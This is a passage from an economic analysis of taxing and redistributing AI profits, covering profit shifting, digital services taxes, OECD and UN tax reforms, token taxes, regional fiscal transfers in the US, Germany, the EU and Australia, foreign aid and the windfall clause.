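Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, point out that AI companies can also move their most valuable assets, which are intangible, to subsidiaries in low-tax countries. Suppose the Irish subsidiary had bought the European rights to the model years ago, when they were cheap, and now pays for its share of the research. The whole €40 would then be Irish profit, and Ireland would collect €6. The United States would collect nothing, because it taxes the profits of American companies' foreign subsidiaries only if those profits were taxed at less than about 14% abroad. Portugal would still get nothing, so in this example profit shifting only affects how Ireland and the United States split the tax.

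Profit shifting does more damage in countries where a multinational has real operations. Campaigners cited by Bajpai estimate that governments lose $311 billion in tax a year to profit shifting and another $169 billion to rich individuals who hide money offshore. Lower-income countries lose $47 billion of the total, equal to 49% of their public health budgets.

### What a tax on AI can recover

The income formula used earlier for the region that buys foreign AI left out taxes. With taxes, Growiec and colleagues write it as

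residents' income = (1 − τK) × (1 − ζK) × capital income + (1 − τH) × wages + (1 − τAI) × (1 − ζAI) × AI income + T

The three τ are the tax rates on capital, human work and AI. The two ζ are the shares of capital and AI that foreigners own, and T is what the government pays out to residents. If the government pays out everything it collects, the formula simplifies to

residents' income = wages + (1 − ζK × (1 − τK)) × capital income + (1 − ζAI × (1 − τAI)) × AI income

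The tax on wages does not change residents' total income, because residents pay it and receive the revenue. A tax raises that total only when foreign owners bear it.

Suppose a country produces 100, of which 50 goes to wages, 30 to capital and 20 to AI. Foreigners own a quarter of the capital and all of the AI. Without taxes, residents receive 50 + 22.5 = 72.5. A 10% tax on capital income raises 3, but residents pay 2.25 of that, so their income rises by only 0.75. A 10% tax on AI income instead raises 2, all from abroad, which brings residents' income to 74.5 and leaves the foreign owners of the AI with 18.

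The gain of 2 depends on the seller paying the tax out of its own profit. If the seller raises its price instead, residents who use AI pay the tax to their own government. The next table assumes users use 1% less AI for every 1% rise in price.

| Part of the tax added to the price | Tax revenue | Cost to users | Net gain for residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Half | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
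| All | 1.8 | 1.9 | −0.1 |

In the last row, residents lose slightly because some give up AI that was worth more to them than its original price. In textbook models, companies in fierce competition pass all of a sales tax on to buyers, while a monopolist may pass on about half. A tax on AI sales therefore recovers money from abroad only to the extent that sellers earn AI rents. A seller that is losing money has no profit to absorb the tax with.

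The table leaves out losses from slower AI adoption. In the OECD's trade model, the median country that failed to adopt AI gained almost nothing from it. If a tax made local companies slower to use AI, the lost gains could easily exceed the tax revenue.

### Digital services taxes

A digital services tax takes a few percent of a large technology company's local revenue, whether or not the company makes a profit. France has charged 3% since 2019 and Britain 2% since 2020. More than a dozen countries have such a tax, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). These taxes mostly cover online advertising, social media and marketplaces, so they usually don't apply to AI subscriptions, though they might apply to revenue from adverts in a chatbot.

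Experience with digital services taxes supports the pessimistic rows of the table, because American companies passed much of the cost on to their customers. In 2020 Google added 2% to British advertisers' bills and 5% to Austrian advertisers' bills, matching the tax in each country. Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2%. Some of these advertisers and sellers may have absorbed the cost themselves.

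Britain's digital services tax raised about £800 million in 2024–25. British companies sell roughly £60 billion of goods to the United States each year, so even mild American retaliation could cost more than the tax raises. On 26 June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies, even if it has a trade deal with the United States. CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* (2026) also reports that about half of the European members of the OECD had proposed, announced or adopted such a tax. The threat came a day after the EU ratified its trade deal with the United States, and the EU did not back down, according to Stan's *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (2026).

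It is unclear whether the president has the power to carry out the threat. In February the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers, and the law he used to replace them allows tariffs for only 150 days. He could also impose tariffs through trade investigations, and in July he announced one into the EU over its fines on technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). But threats have already worked against other countries. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. India also abolished its levy on online advertising that year.

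### Pillar One and the global minimum tax

In 2021 more than 135 countries agreed on a two-part reform negotiated through the OECD, and Bajpai reports that implementation has since stalled. Pillar One was meant to replace digital services taxes by giving customers' countries the right to tax part of the profits of the largest multinationals. It applies to companies with more than €20 billion of revenue and a profit margin above 10%. A quarter of the profit above that margin goes to the countries where the customers are:

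reallocated profit = 25% × (profit − 10% of revenue)

On the €100 subscription, Portugal could tax 25% × (40 − 10) = €7.50 of profit. At a tax rate of 20%, it would collect €1.50. It would collect nothing from a developer with large sales but no profit, even if the product replaced many Portuguese office workers.

Pillar One cannot take effect without the United States. The treaty needs ratification by countries that are home to at least 60% of the companies it covers, and nearly half of those companies are American. Trump declared in January 2025 that the OECD deal had no force in the United States.

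The other part, Pillar Two, is a global minimum tax of 15% on groups with more than €750 million of revenue. Suppose a group earns €100 in a country with no company tax. That country can collect the €15 minimum tax. If it doesn't, the group's home country can. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can share the €15, based on how many employees and how much physical property the group has in each. Sales to customers don't affect the shares, so a country that only buys AI gets none of the €15.

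In January 2026 the countries behind the deal settled the terms of the exemption the G7 had promised American companies. The home-country rule and the backstop do not apply to groups with American parents, because the United States has its own minimum tax. A country can still charge the minimum on profits that an American company's subsidiary reports there. Ireland can therefore still collect its 15%, but France cannot top up the tax on profits that an American AI company reports in a tax haven.

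### The UN tax talks

Developing countries want profits taxed where the customers are. African states, led by Nigeria, started the UN process for a tax convention in 2022. Negotiators are now meeting in Nairobi for a session that began on 30 November 2026, and they plan three more before sending the convention and two protocols to the General Assembly in September 2027.

One of the protocols concerns cross-border services. The July draft would let a country tax automated digital services when the users are there, even if the seller has no office there. Its examples include cloud computing, according to EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026). AI subscriptions would probably qualify too, because they involve almost no human work by the seller. The seller could choose between a tax on the whole payment, at a rate the draft leaves blank, and an ordinary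 tax on a "reasonable allocation" of its profit.

*The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross-border services* (2026), Heitmüller's analysis for the International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD), finds a weakness in the draft's profit option, which counts only the profit of the company that provides the service. If the Irish subsidiary paid a higher licence fee and kept just €1 of profit on the €100 subscription, Portugal could tax no more than that €1. The UN's existing model treaty has a similar option, but it taxes 30% of local revenue multiplied by the profit margin of the whole multinational group. With the group's 40% margin, that gives €12 of taxable profit on the same subscription.

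The protocol's most useful feature may be the tax credit. If a customer's country takes €5 from the payment and the seller's home country deducts that €5 from the seller's tax bill, the home country bears the tax and the seller has no reason to raise its price. According to ICTD, few of the large exporting countries now give such credits for remote services unless a treaty requires it. The draft protocol would require them, but only up to the home tax on the same income. If Ireland collected €1.50 on the subscription, it would credit €1.50, and the other €3.50 would fall on the seller or the customer.

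The protocol could be nearly irrelevant for countries that already have tax treaties, because the draft doesn't settle whether the new rules would override them. Those treaties cover 81% of the world's services imports. Eversheds Sutherland's *First to finish* explains that a domestic law generally doesn't change a treaty until the two countries renegotiate it.

Poor countries are mostly free to tax foreign AI sellers today. Treaties cover only 11% of low-income countries' services imports, and many developing countries already withhold tax from payments abroad, according to RegFollower. Signing the protocol would get poor countries tax credits but would also cap their rates.

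The United States, the largest AI exporter, has left the talks and said that it will reject the outcome. Australia, Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea also voted against the terms on which the negotiations started. If Ireland joined and the United States did not, an American developer could keep a sale to Portugal outside the protocol by selling directly from California. Negotiators still disagree about taxing rights, existing treaties and how much of the protocols a country may opt out of, according to PwC's *UN tax negotiations move from concepts to treaty text* (2026).

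### Token taxes

AI models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and developers often charge by the token. Irwin and colleagues propose that AI companies pay a surcharge on these sales, for instance 10% of the bill, to the government of the country where the customer is. They argue that this would give countries without AI companies a share of the revenue, and that companies could not avoid it by moving data centres or patents to a tax haven. Small sellers would be exempt.

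Irwin and colleagues would enforce the tax through the cloud companies whose computers run the models. These companies already record how much computing each customer uses and could check the number of tokens. If the check failed, the tax authority would charge a standard amount for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody can yet count tokens reliably from outside. A seller might hide the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers, and a company that runs a free model on its own machines would receive no bill.

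Much of this may be unnecessary because the proposed tax is a percentage of the bill, so the authority mainly needs the invoice, as it does for VAT. Also like VAT, the tax would apply only to final consumers, so a company that replaced its bookkeepers with AI would pay nothing. Economists often recommend exempting business purchases because taxing them distorts production. But Irwin and colleagues also present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, meant to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers, and the exemption removes that effect when companies choose between the two.

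Irwin and colleagues discuss several objections themselves:

- **Higher prices.** Sellers may pass the tax on, and people who can barely afford AI may stop using it. Irwin and colleagues want economists to model this before any country adopts the tax.
- **Slower adoption.** Cheaper AI spreads to more uses, and a tax would slow that down. They would wait until AI has transformed the economy and sellers' profits have passed a threshold.
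- **Retaliation.** The United States and China could use their control of chips and models to block the tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries act together, and point out that the EU passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition.

Waiting for high profits is sensible because sellers can then absorb more of the tax. The answer to the threat of retaliation is weaker. The EU has a market that American companies would not want to lose, but the 2026 tariff threats were still aimed at European taxes. A group of small African countries would have much less to bargain with.

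Irwin and colleagues also prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing operations. If a model becomes twice as efficient, it needs half the operations to write the same 1,000 tokens, so a tax on operations would lose half its revenue. A tax set as a percentage of the bill would also lose half its revenue if competition halved the price. A fixed charge per token would avoid this, but it would equal a larger share of the price as prices fell.

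Growiec and colleagues find that a token tax could reduce inequality even more than a tax on capital in the short run, since ownership of AI is so concentrated. They expect the tax to become less useful once AI can do all essential work, because software would then be abundant and the physical equipment that runs it scarce. Income would go to the owners of chips, data centres and robots, so Growiec and colleagues would tax that capital or share it out instead. A country whose AI runs on machines abroad has no such capital to tax. A country that hosts data centres can tax land, which nobody can move, and electricity, which is easy to measure.

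The table compares what the customer's country would collect from the €100 subscription if the group made €40 of profit on it and if it made none, assuming a 20% company tax rate.

| Instrument | €40 profit | No profit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present treaty rules | €0 | €0 | In force |
| 3% digital services tax, if extended to AI | €3.00 | €3.00 | In over a dozen countries, under American tariff threats |
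| Pillar One | €1.50 | €0 | Stalled |
| Global minimum tax | €0 | €0 | In force, with American groups partly exempt |
| UN model treaty, profit option | €2.40 | €0 | Countries can add it to their treaties; UN protocol under negotiation |
| 10% token tax | €10.00 | €10.00 | Proposal |

The taxes that raise the most ignore the seller's costs, which also makes them the likeliest to end up in the customer's bill.

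### Ireland's share

Ireland collects tax on AI profits because the sellers are based there, at least legally. Its corporation tax receipts rose from less than €5 billion in 2014 to about €28 billion in 2024, or roughly €5,200 per resident. The 2024 figure excludes about €11 billion in back taxes from Apple, which the Irish government had fought in court for eight years to avoid collecting. Ten companies, most of them American, pay more than half of the €28 billion.

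The government is putting 0.8% of output into a fund for future spending each year until 2035, and €2 billion into an infrastructure fund each year until 2030. At the 2025 level of output, this totals nearly €7 billion a year, about a quarter of the 2024 receipts. Most of the rest pays for ordinary spending, so the budget would be in trouble if a few companies left. But if Irish office workers lose their jobs to AI, the government can at least tax some of the companies that profit.

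Ireland attracted foreign companies' profits with more than low tax rates. It has courted foreign companies since the 1950s, speaks English, and has been inside the European market for half a century. When international rules began to require some real activity behind reported profits, American companies that already had factories and thousands of staff in Ireland could easily move their patents there. An African country that matched Ireland's tax rate would not have this combination of advantages.

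Ireland's size matters at least as much. Suppose a large country taxes its own companies' profits of 100 at 25%. If it cuts the rate to 15%, it loses 10 in revenue and must attract 67 of foreign profit to recover it. A small country whose companies earn 5 loses only 0.5 and needs just 3.3. Ireland's revenue is large per person only because a few million people share the tax on profits made from customers all over Europe. Spread over the EU's 450 million people, €28 billion would be about €62 each.

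If many countries copied Ireland, they would be competing for the same profits, and the minimum tax now limits how far they can undercut each other. Ireland could lose its own share too, because a change in American tax law could draw patents back to the United States, and an AI slump would cut the profits of the few companies that pay most of the tax. At the Nairobi talks, India proposed defining harmful tax practices as those that "distort cross-border taxation or erode the tax base of another jurisdiction". Countries from several regions supported this, according to *UN tax convention* (2025), a running account by the campaign group Tax Justice Network. Such a definition might well cover some of the rules that brought companies to Ireland. But the current draft doesn't oblige any country to abolish harmful practices, and Spain, Belgium and Austria were among those that opposed stronger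 wording.

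## Transfers between regions of one country

The US federal government taxes profits and high salaries in San Francisco and pays for pensions and health care in Ohio from the same budget, so some of what an AI company earns from Ohio returns there without the two states having to negotiate. Portugal, by contrast, gets no tax from the profit on an AI subscription sold in Lisbon, and a treaty to change that may be years away.

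### How a shared budget moves money

When a town in Ohio loses its main employer, its residents earn less and owe less federal income tax. Some claim unemployment benefits, and others retire early and draw Social Security, the federal pension. The federal government keeps paying for the town's highways and hospitals. Taxpayers elsewhere or lenders cover the difference, and Congress doesn't have to vote on any of this.

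Sala-i-Martin and Sachs, in *Fiscal Federalism and Optimum Currency Areas*, estimated that when income per person in an American region falls by $1, federal taxes fall by about 34 cents and federal transfers rise by about 6 cents, so residents lose only 60 cents. Later estimates of this offset are lower. Nikolov and Pasimeni (2019), in *Fiscal Stabilization in the United States*, cite one of 20 cents per dollar for 1996–2011, all of it through taxes. Regressions that start from a fall in regional output, rather than income, find that the federal budget absorbs only 7–13% of it, partly because company owners absorb much of the shock before it reaches personal income.

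Some of the help depends on Congress, which extends joint state-federal unemployment benefits in deep recessions and borrows to fund the extension. Flows between states through the federal budget averaged 1.5% of American output in 1980–2005 and reached 9% in 2009–10, according to research that Nikolov and Pasimeni cite. Wilson's *Federalism, fiscal savings, and information asymmetries* (2018) finds that the federal government insures states less against local downturns than against national ones, and that states whose economies move independently of the rest build up larger reserves. Because Congress acts when the whole country is in trouble, regions hurt by AI during a national boom may get only the help that is automatic.

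### Smoothing a change and closing a gap

A transfer can offset part of a change in a region's income, narrow an existing gap between regions, or do both. Suppose income per resident is 120 in region A and 80 in region B. It then rises to 124 in A and falls to 76 in B, so the gap widens from 40 to 48. Three rules for moving money from A to B treat this change differently.

| Rule | Gap before | Gap after | Standing gap closed | Widening absorbed |
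|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays B a fixed 8 every year | 24 | 32 | 40% | 0% |
| A pays B 40% of any fall below B's usual income | 40 | 44.8 | 0% | 40% |
| A common budget moves 40% of each region's distance from the average | 24 | 28.8 | 40% | 40% |

The risk-sharing regressions measure only the last column. The column before it also matters for a lasting loss, which becomes a standing gap. Under the second rule, B's "usual" income would eventually adjust to its new income, and the payments would stop.

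Taxes and benefits reach people directly, while equalisation grants go to regional governments under a formula that brings poorer regions' public revenue closer to the national average. Before a 2020 reform, German states first shared out VAT so that those with low receipts got more. Richer states then paid poorer ones, and the federal government topped up the states that were still behind. Hepp and von Hagen, in *Fiscal Federalism in Germany*, find that this system, together with the sharing of taxes between the states and the federal government, cut differences in income per person between states by 36.9% in 1970–94 and by about 38.6% afterwards.

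Equalisation does much less for residents in the year of a shock. Von Hagen and Hepp, in *Regional Risk Sharing and Redistribution in the German Federation*, find that it responded strongly to differences in tax revenue but only weakly to differences in income, so it insured state budgets well and gave almost no insurance against shocks to regional income. If a steelworks closes, equalisation keeps the local schools open but doesn't replace the steelworkers' pay.

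### German states before and after unification

The most detailed German estimates come from Hepp and von Hagen, who applied the American method to the ten western states for 1970–94 and to all 16 states for 1995–2006. They count taxes, social insurance and equalisation together as the government sector. Their "factor markets" category combines the capital channel with the pay of people who commute to another state.

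| Share of a shock absorbed (%) | West, 1970–94 | All states, 1995–2006 | East only, 1995–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 54 | 10 | 20 |
| Factor markets | 20 | 50.5 | 34 |
| Credit | 17 | 17.5 | 18 |
| Uncushioned | 9 | 21 | 24 |

Before German unification, taxes and social insurance absorbed about 50% of a shock and equalisation less than 5%. After 1995 the government's share fell to about 10%, and markets absorbed most of the shock. In the western states alone, factor markets absorbed 63% and government about 17%, and the share left unabsorbed rose only from 9% to 13%.

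Hepp and von Hagen's explanation is that, after unification, the German budget also had to send very large, steady transfers from west to east. All the western states became net payers, and less money then moved between them in response to their own ups and downs. A budget can therefore move far more money than before and still do less to smooth regional economic swings. This could happen again if AI created a large permanent gap between regions.

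The size of the change is less certain. The later period covers only 12 years, and the statistical offices changed their accounting methods between the two periods. Estimates for the earlier period also vary widely. Buettner (2001), in *Fiscal Federalism and Interstate Risk Sharing*, found that fiscal flows in West Germany absorbed about as much as in the United States. Hepp and von Hagen put Buettner's estimate at around 15% of a shock to state income, and list another economist's estimates for similar years that range from over 40% to more than 80%. These studies define state income differently, which changes how much of a shock is left for the government to absorb.

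Whether markets or governments absorb a region's losses also matters to households. Hepp and von Hagen point out that market insurance protects people with diversified investments, while public insurance protects everyone who pays tax or draws benefits.

### American states without a common budget

The risk-sharing regressions do not count any fall in output that the budget prevents. If unemployment benefits keep a town's shops open, the shop workers keep their jobs and there is a smaller shock to absorb.

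*Does US Fiscal Integration Stabilize Regional Business Cycles?* (Beraja, 2023) estimates this effect by simulating the US economy without the transfers, using data on 48 states from 2006 to 2011. Beraja first estimates how net federal transfers to a state respond to its employment, wages and wealth. Between 2006 and 2010, if a state's wage income grew 10 percentage points less than another's, its transfers grew about 12 points more. Beraja then estimates how employment, wages and wealth react to shocks to household spending, productivity and wealth. Next, Beraja uses assumptions from economic theory to separate behaviour that would stay the same under any policy, such as how employers set wages, from the effects of the transfers. Finally, Beraja simulates the same shocks in a scenario where the federal government announces at the end of 2007 that the transfers will stop.

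In 2010, the standard deviation of employment across states was 2.6%, so roughly two-thirds of states were within 2.6% of the national average. Without transfers between states, it would have been 3.5%. Over the long run, the standard deviation is 3.5% with the transfers and 4.9% without them. Two years after a typical fall in household spending, employment in the affected state is 1.2% lower with the transfers and 2.1% lower without them.

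The result depends heavily on the method. An older technique that removes the transfers without letting people adjust their plans and expectations gives a long-run figure of only 4.0%. Beraja adds that the estimate may overstate the benefit if private insurance would have grown in place of the transfers.

Most of the improvement in 2010 (0.7 of the 0.9 points) came from softening falls in household spending, such as those that followed the housing crash. An AI shock would instead start with employers needing fewer people. Beraja's model also assumes that states have the same mix of industries, so it cannot represent a region that AI hits because of what it produces. Still, dismissed workers spend less in local shops, and the federal budget would soften the resulting losses.

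### Why the EU budget cushions so little

The EU budget equals about 1% of the EU's output, while the American federal budget equals about 20% of American output. According to Nikolov and Pasimeni, around 80% of the EU budget goes back to the member states, mainly through programmes whose size doesn't depend on how each economy is doing that year. The EU cannot tax residents directly. Governments pay it a fixed percentage of their national income, so if a country's income falls by €10 billion, its contribution falls by €100 million at most. The EU also pays no unemployment benefits or pensions to the general public.

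Nikolov and Pasimeni cite research finding that the EU's cushioning effect on income losses is thirty times smaller than that of the United States. By that estimate, the EU absorbs less than one cent of each dollar of lost income, compared with 20 cents for the US federal government.

The EU budget helps to close long-standing gaps between members, because its funds for poorer regions bring some eastern members more than they pay in. In 2020 the member states agreed to borrow jointly for a recovery fund that favoured the countries hit hardest by the pandemic, but this took months of bargaining, and every national parliament had to approve the borrowing. If AI eliminated a tenth of one EU country's office jobs, that country's government would have to pay almost all of the resulting costs.

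### Western Australia's mining boom

Australia shares all the revenue from its 10% goods and services tax (GST) between its states. An independent body, the Commonwealth Grants Commission, estimates how much each state could raise at average tax rates and what it would cost to provide average services there. The result is a number called the state's relativity:

state's GST ≈ relativity × its share of the population × total GST

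Australia divides its goods and services tax revenue among the states and territories by population, adjusted by a factor called a relativity. A relativity of 1 gives a state its population share. In 2017–18 the Northern Territory, which is remote and expensive to serve, had a relativity of 4.66 and received about A$11,900 per resident. Western Australia had a relativity of 0.34 and received about A$880 per resident.

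In 1910, Western Australia was the first state to get a special grant from the national government, and before the mining boom of the 2000s it received slightly more than its population share of the GST. Iron ore then made its government rich and turned the state into a payer. Its relativity fell below 0.30 in 2015–16, according to the Australian Treasury's *Productivity Commission inquiry into horizontal fiscal equalisation* (2018). Because the formula works with a delay, the payments fell furthest after ore prices had dropped and the state's economy was struggling. GST supplied a quarter of the state's revenue in 2006–07 but only a tenth by 2018–19.

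In 2018 Australia's national government changed the rules so that no state would receive less per person than the stronger of New South Wales and Victoria, the two largest states. Each state would also receive at least 0.70 of an equal per-person share from 2022–23, and at least 0.75 from 2024–25. The government would add A$600 million a year to the pool, rising to A$850 million. Every state except Western Australia opposed the change, but the government did not need their consent. It gave the states a temporary guarantee that the change would leave none of them worse off.

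The government expected the boom to fade and the guarantee to cost nothing, but iron ore stayed expensive. The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, estimated in its interim report *GST distribution reforms* (14 August 2026) that the guarantee had cost almost A$23 billion up to 2024–25, compared with a forecast of about A$5 billion. It now costs about A$6 billion a year and could cost A$12 billion if ore prices or production rise. The top-up payments will cost A$60 billion by the end of the decade, according to the Kyabram Free Press. If the guarantee expires as planned in 2029–30, the other states will bear the cost.

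The Commission found that Western Australia received enough GST in 2024–25 to cover 113% of its assessed needs, compared with 98% for the other states before the guarantee payments. It also found that the new benchmark can have perverse effects. For example, if a bushfire weakens the finances of New South Wales, Western Australia's relativity rises along with that of New South Wales, even though the fire did not affect Western Australia. The Commission would prefer to return to the old system, with a correction for states that dominate one source of revenue. If the government keeps most of the 2018 rules, the Commission wants it to drop the benchmark, keep the 0.75 floor and make the guarantee permanent, according to the report's summary, reprinted in Fremantle Shipping News (2026). The final report is due by 31 December 2026.

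Western Australia's GST deal may not change. *The Australian GST* (Rovinsky, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has promised "no change to WA GST arrangements whilst I'm prime minister". *Pragmatism holds Albanese to bad GST carve up* (Grattan, 2026) finds the case for scrapping the deal compelling and attributes the promise to politics. The WA Government's campaign page, *GST Reforms WA*, warns that the state could lose about A$6 billion a year, or roughly A$2,000 per resident.

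Cormann, who helped introduce the rule as finance minister, defends it in *Unwinding the 2018 GST reforms would take Australia backwards*. He argues that no other state has received less than about 80 cents in the dollar, so even at 75 cents Western Australia gives up more than any other state has. His comparison of the payments is correct, but no other state has had as much mining revenue. The treasurer of New South Wales, Daniel Mookhey, told the inquiry that a powerhouse economy should not need a privileged place in the federation, according to The Queenslander's *GST revolt continues with treasurer's 'privilege' claim* (2026).

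### Regions that host AI

Western Australia received help for decades, then renegotiated when its turn came to pay. The theory of insurance between regions predicts this behavior once everyone knows which regions have won. A region that grows rich on AI could do the same. Western Australia has about a tenth of Australia's people, but it elects enough members of parliament to matter in a close election. California has a similar share of the US population. In 2025, members of Congress from New York, New Jersey and California held out for a larger federal tax deduction for people who pay high state taxes. The deduction mainly helps well-paid residents of rich states.

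California's position differs from Western Australia's in several ways. The United States has no general equalisation formula, so California has no relativity to dispute, and its residents contribute to the common budget through federal taxes at the same rates as everyone else. AI companies can also move their headquarters, and their founders can move their homes, whereas iron ore deposits stay where they are. California can therefore warn that they might leave, which Western Australia never could, although they would still owe federal tax anywhere in the country.

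A state government owns the ore mined in its territory and collects a royalty on each tonne, but a region that hosts a data centre has no ownership stake in it. Most of the output that the data centre adds goes to its owner, so an equalisation formula based on regional output would cut the host's grants, possibly by more than its residents had gained. Australia's formula avoids this because it is based on how much revenue a government could raise.

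### What AI does to the tax base

Shared budgets cushion regions mainly through taxes on wages. Nikolov and Pasimeni find that in the United States, personal income tax and Social Security do more to cushion shocks that hit regions differently than federal company tax, which mostly helps against shocks that hit the whole country. If AI shifts income from wages to profits and governments shift their taxes the same way, they will rely more on the tax that does less for struggling regions.

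National governments may also collect less tax. In the earlier bookkeeping example, companies replaced staff who earned 20 with an AI service that cost them 12 and cost its seller 3 to run. Suppose the government takes 25% of wages in income and payroll taxes, and 21% of company profits. It loses 5 from the wages, but gains 1.7 from the companies' extra profit of 8 and 1.9 from the seller's profit of 9. That leaves it 1.4 short before it pays any unemployment benefit. If the seller is foreign and pays its tax abroad, the shortfall is 3.3. The dismissed workers still owe less tax, so the mechanism still works for their region, but the country as a whole has less money to pay for it.

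The way a country divides company tax between regions also affects which of them gain or lose from AI. Germany divides it by the wages a company pays in each place. Suppose a company pays wages of 60 in Saarland and 40 in Bavaria and makes a profit of 50. Saarland can tax 30 of that profit. The company then replaces two-thirds of its Saarland staff with AI, and its profit rises to 70. Saarland now has 20 of the 60 in wages, so it can tax only about 23 of the profit. It loses both wage tax and company tax, and equalisation has to make up for both. Most American states that tax profits now divide them by where the customers are, so Illinois can tax part of what a Californian AI developer earns from customers in Chicago.

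Regions can also give up revenue through tax breaks. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other American state, exempts their equipment from sales tax, and the state legislature's auditors put the cost at $928 million in the 2023 budget year. Some Virginian counties earn a great deal from property tax on the buildings, so the exemption may pay off for the state as a whole. But when many states offer similar exemptions, companies collect tax breaks for data centres that they would have had to build somewhere anyway. Because these are state taxes, the exemptions don't directly shrink the national budget, but they leave host states with less to spend on residents who lose work to AI.

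### Do transfers make regions careless?

A region that keeps little of any extra revenue has little reason to raise it. German states collect the taxes themselves, including those they share with the federal government. Suppose a tax inspector costs a state €80,000 a year and finds €500,000 in unpaid tax. If the state keeps only a tenth of that after sharing and equalisation, it loses €30,000 by hiring the inspector, although the country as a whole gains €420,000. Von Hagen and Hepp found that German states' tax revenues followed their output less closely over time, and suggest that states may have been trying less hard to collect, though the pattern could have other causes, such as changes in tax law.

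The Australian evidence is more reassuring. The Productivity Commission found little sign that equalisation had influenced state governments' decisions, and its modelling suggests that the 2018 changes improved their incentives only marginally. One reason is that the formula counts what a state could raise at average tax rates. A state that cuts its payroll tax to attract companies gets hardly any extra GST, so it bears nearly all of the lost revenue itself.

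This protection fails when one state has nearly all of a tax base, because its own tax rate is then the average rate. If Western Australia raised its iron ore royalties to collect another A$100 million, the old formula would share almost all of that among the states, leaving Western Australia with roughly its population share, about a tenth. That matches the WA Government's complaint that other states receive almost 90% of its iron ore and lithium royalties. The complaint is partly out of date. The Commission finds that under the 2018 rules, Western Australia loses no GST when its finances improve, and sometimes gains.

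The same problem could arise with AI in a country that equalises. If one region hosted almost all the data centres and taxed them, it would lose most of the revenue to the other regions. If it exempted them, the other regions would bear most of the cost. That region would therefore have good reason to compete for data centres with tax breaks. The Commission's preferred correction, a special rule for the dominant state, would need to cover data centres before such tax breaks became routine.

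## Aid, company pledges and shared access between countries

Countries don't share a budget the way Australian or German states do. Most of what one government pays towards another country's needs is foreign aid, and the donor's parliament can change the amount every year. Rich countries gave about $174 billion in 2025, according to the OECD's preliminary count. That was 0.26% of their combined national income and nearly a quarter less than in 2024 after inflation. The United States cut the most. Its giving fell by more than half, and it closed its aid agency, USAID, in July 2025. Britain, Germany and France have also cut their aid.

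### Aid next to AI profits

Nikolov and Pasimeni cite an estimate that an extra dollar of income in one American state sends about 20 cents to the federal budget. An extra dollar in a donor country sends about a quarter of a cent abroad as aid, and only if the government keeps aid at the same share of income. At that share, if AI added $1 trillion a year to donors' incomes, aid would rise by $2.6 billion. Some of that would be spent inside the donor countries, which counted about $28 billion spent on refugees at home as aid in 2024.

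So far, chipmakers have earned far more from AI than the companies that develop the models. Nvidia made a profit of about $120 billion in the year to January 2026, equal to two-thirds of all rich countries' aid in 2025. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the model developer's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin at 11%, which implies a profit of roughly $1.8 billion, or $7 billion a year at the same pace. If AI rents reached 1% of world output, about $1.2 trillion a year, aid at its 2025 level would equal a seventh of them.

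Share ownership has also moved more money than aid. Price rises added $2.2 trillion to the value of American shares owned by foreigners in the year to June 2025, more than 12 times a year's aid. Emerging economies received roughly $200 billion of that gain, mostly in China and the Gulf. Aid still matters far more than shares in the poorest countries. Donor governments gave African countries about $42 billion directly in 2024, more than the total value of the American shares that Africans own.

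Aid is also a poor form of insurance, because donors decide how much to give after they know who needs it and how their own budgets look. Donors cut aid in 2025 while AI profits were rising. Researchers at the Chinese think tank Pangoal argue that governments under budget pressure cut the broadest benefits first, so income from jointly owned assets is safer than yearly taxes. Their 2026 commentary in Yicai, *分配成为决定AI社会走向的关键* ("Distribution is the key to where an AI society goes"), is about sharing AI's gains within a society, but the 2025 aid cuts fit the argument well.

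### The windfall clause

A company could instead promise part of its future profits, as Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI company that signs the clause owes nothing unless its profits become enormous relative to the world economy. It must then give away a rising share of them for the benefit of humanity.

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the idea with brackets that work like those of an income tax. The company pays nothing on profit up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profit between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profit between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. World output is now about $120 trillion, so the brackets start at $120 billion, $1.2 trillion and $12 trillion. A company with a profit of $2 trillion would pay

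0% × $120 billion + 1% × $1,080 billion + 20% × $800 billion = $171 billion

| Company's yearly profit | Share of world output | Payment | Payment as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.08% | $0 | 0% |
| $500 billion | 0.4% | $3.8 billion | 0.8% |
| $2 trillion | 1.7% | $171 billion | 8.5% |
| $15 trillion | 12.5% | $3.7 trillion | 24% |

Nvidia's $120 billion profit is right at the first threshold, while Anthropic's would have to grow about sixteenfold to reach it. A company would have to earn $2 trillion a year for its payment to match the aid rich countries gave in 2025. If $171 billion were divided among the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would get about $245.

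The payment depends heavily on how many companies share the profit. If ten companies each earned $200 billion, their combined profit would also be $2 trillion, but each would owe 1% of $80 billion, for a total of only $8 billion. The clause therefore covers a world in which one or two companies win almost everything. If several companies shared large AI rents, they would pay very little unless the clause had lower thresholds or a threshold for the whole industry.

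A company that signs the clause early, before anyone knows which companies will win, provides something close to real insurance. Signing costs little while huge profits are unlikely. If investors see a 1% chance that the company will earn $2 trillion a year, the expected payment is $1.7 billion a year. At a 20% chance, it is $34 billion. Korinek and Stiglitz's point about workers who try to insure themselves too late also applies to companies, because each year of successful AI development makes the clause more expensive to sign. The clause pays when a company's profit is large, whether or not anyone has lost income. Like AI shares, it does not protect a country if competition keeps AI profits low while the country's exporters lose their customers.

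### Competition, shareholders and enforcement

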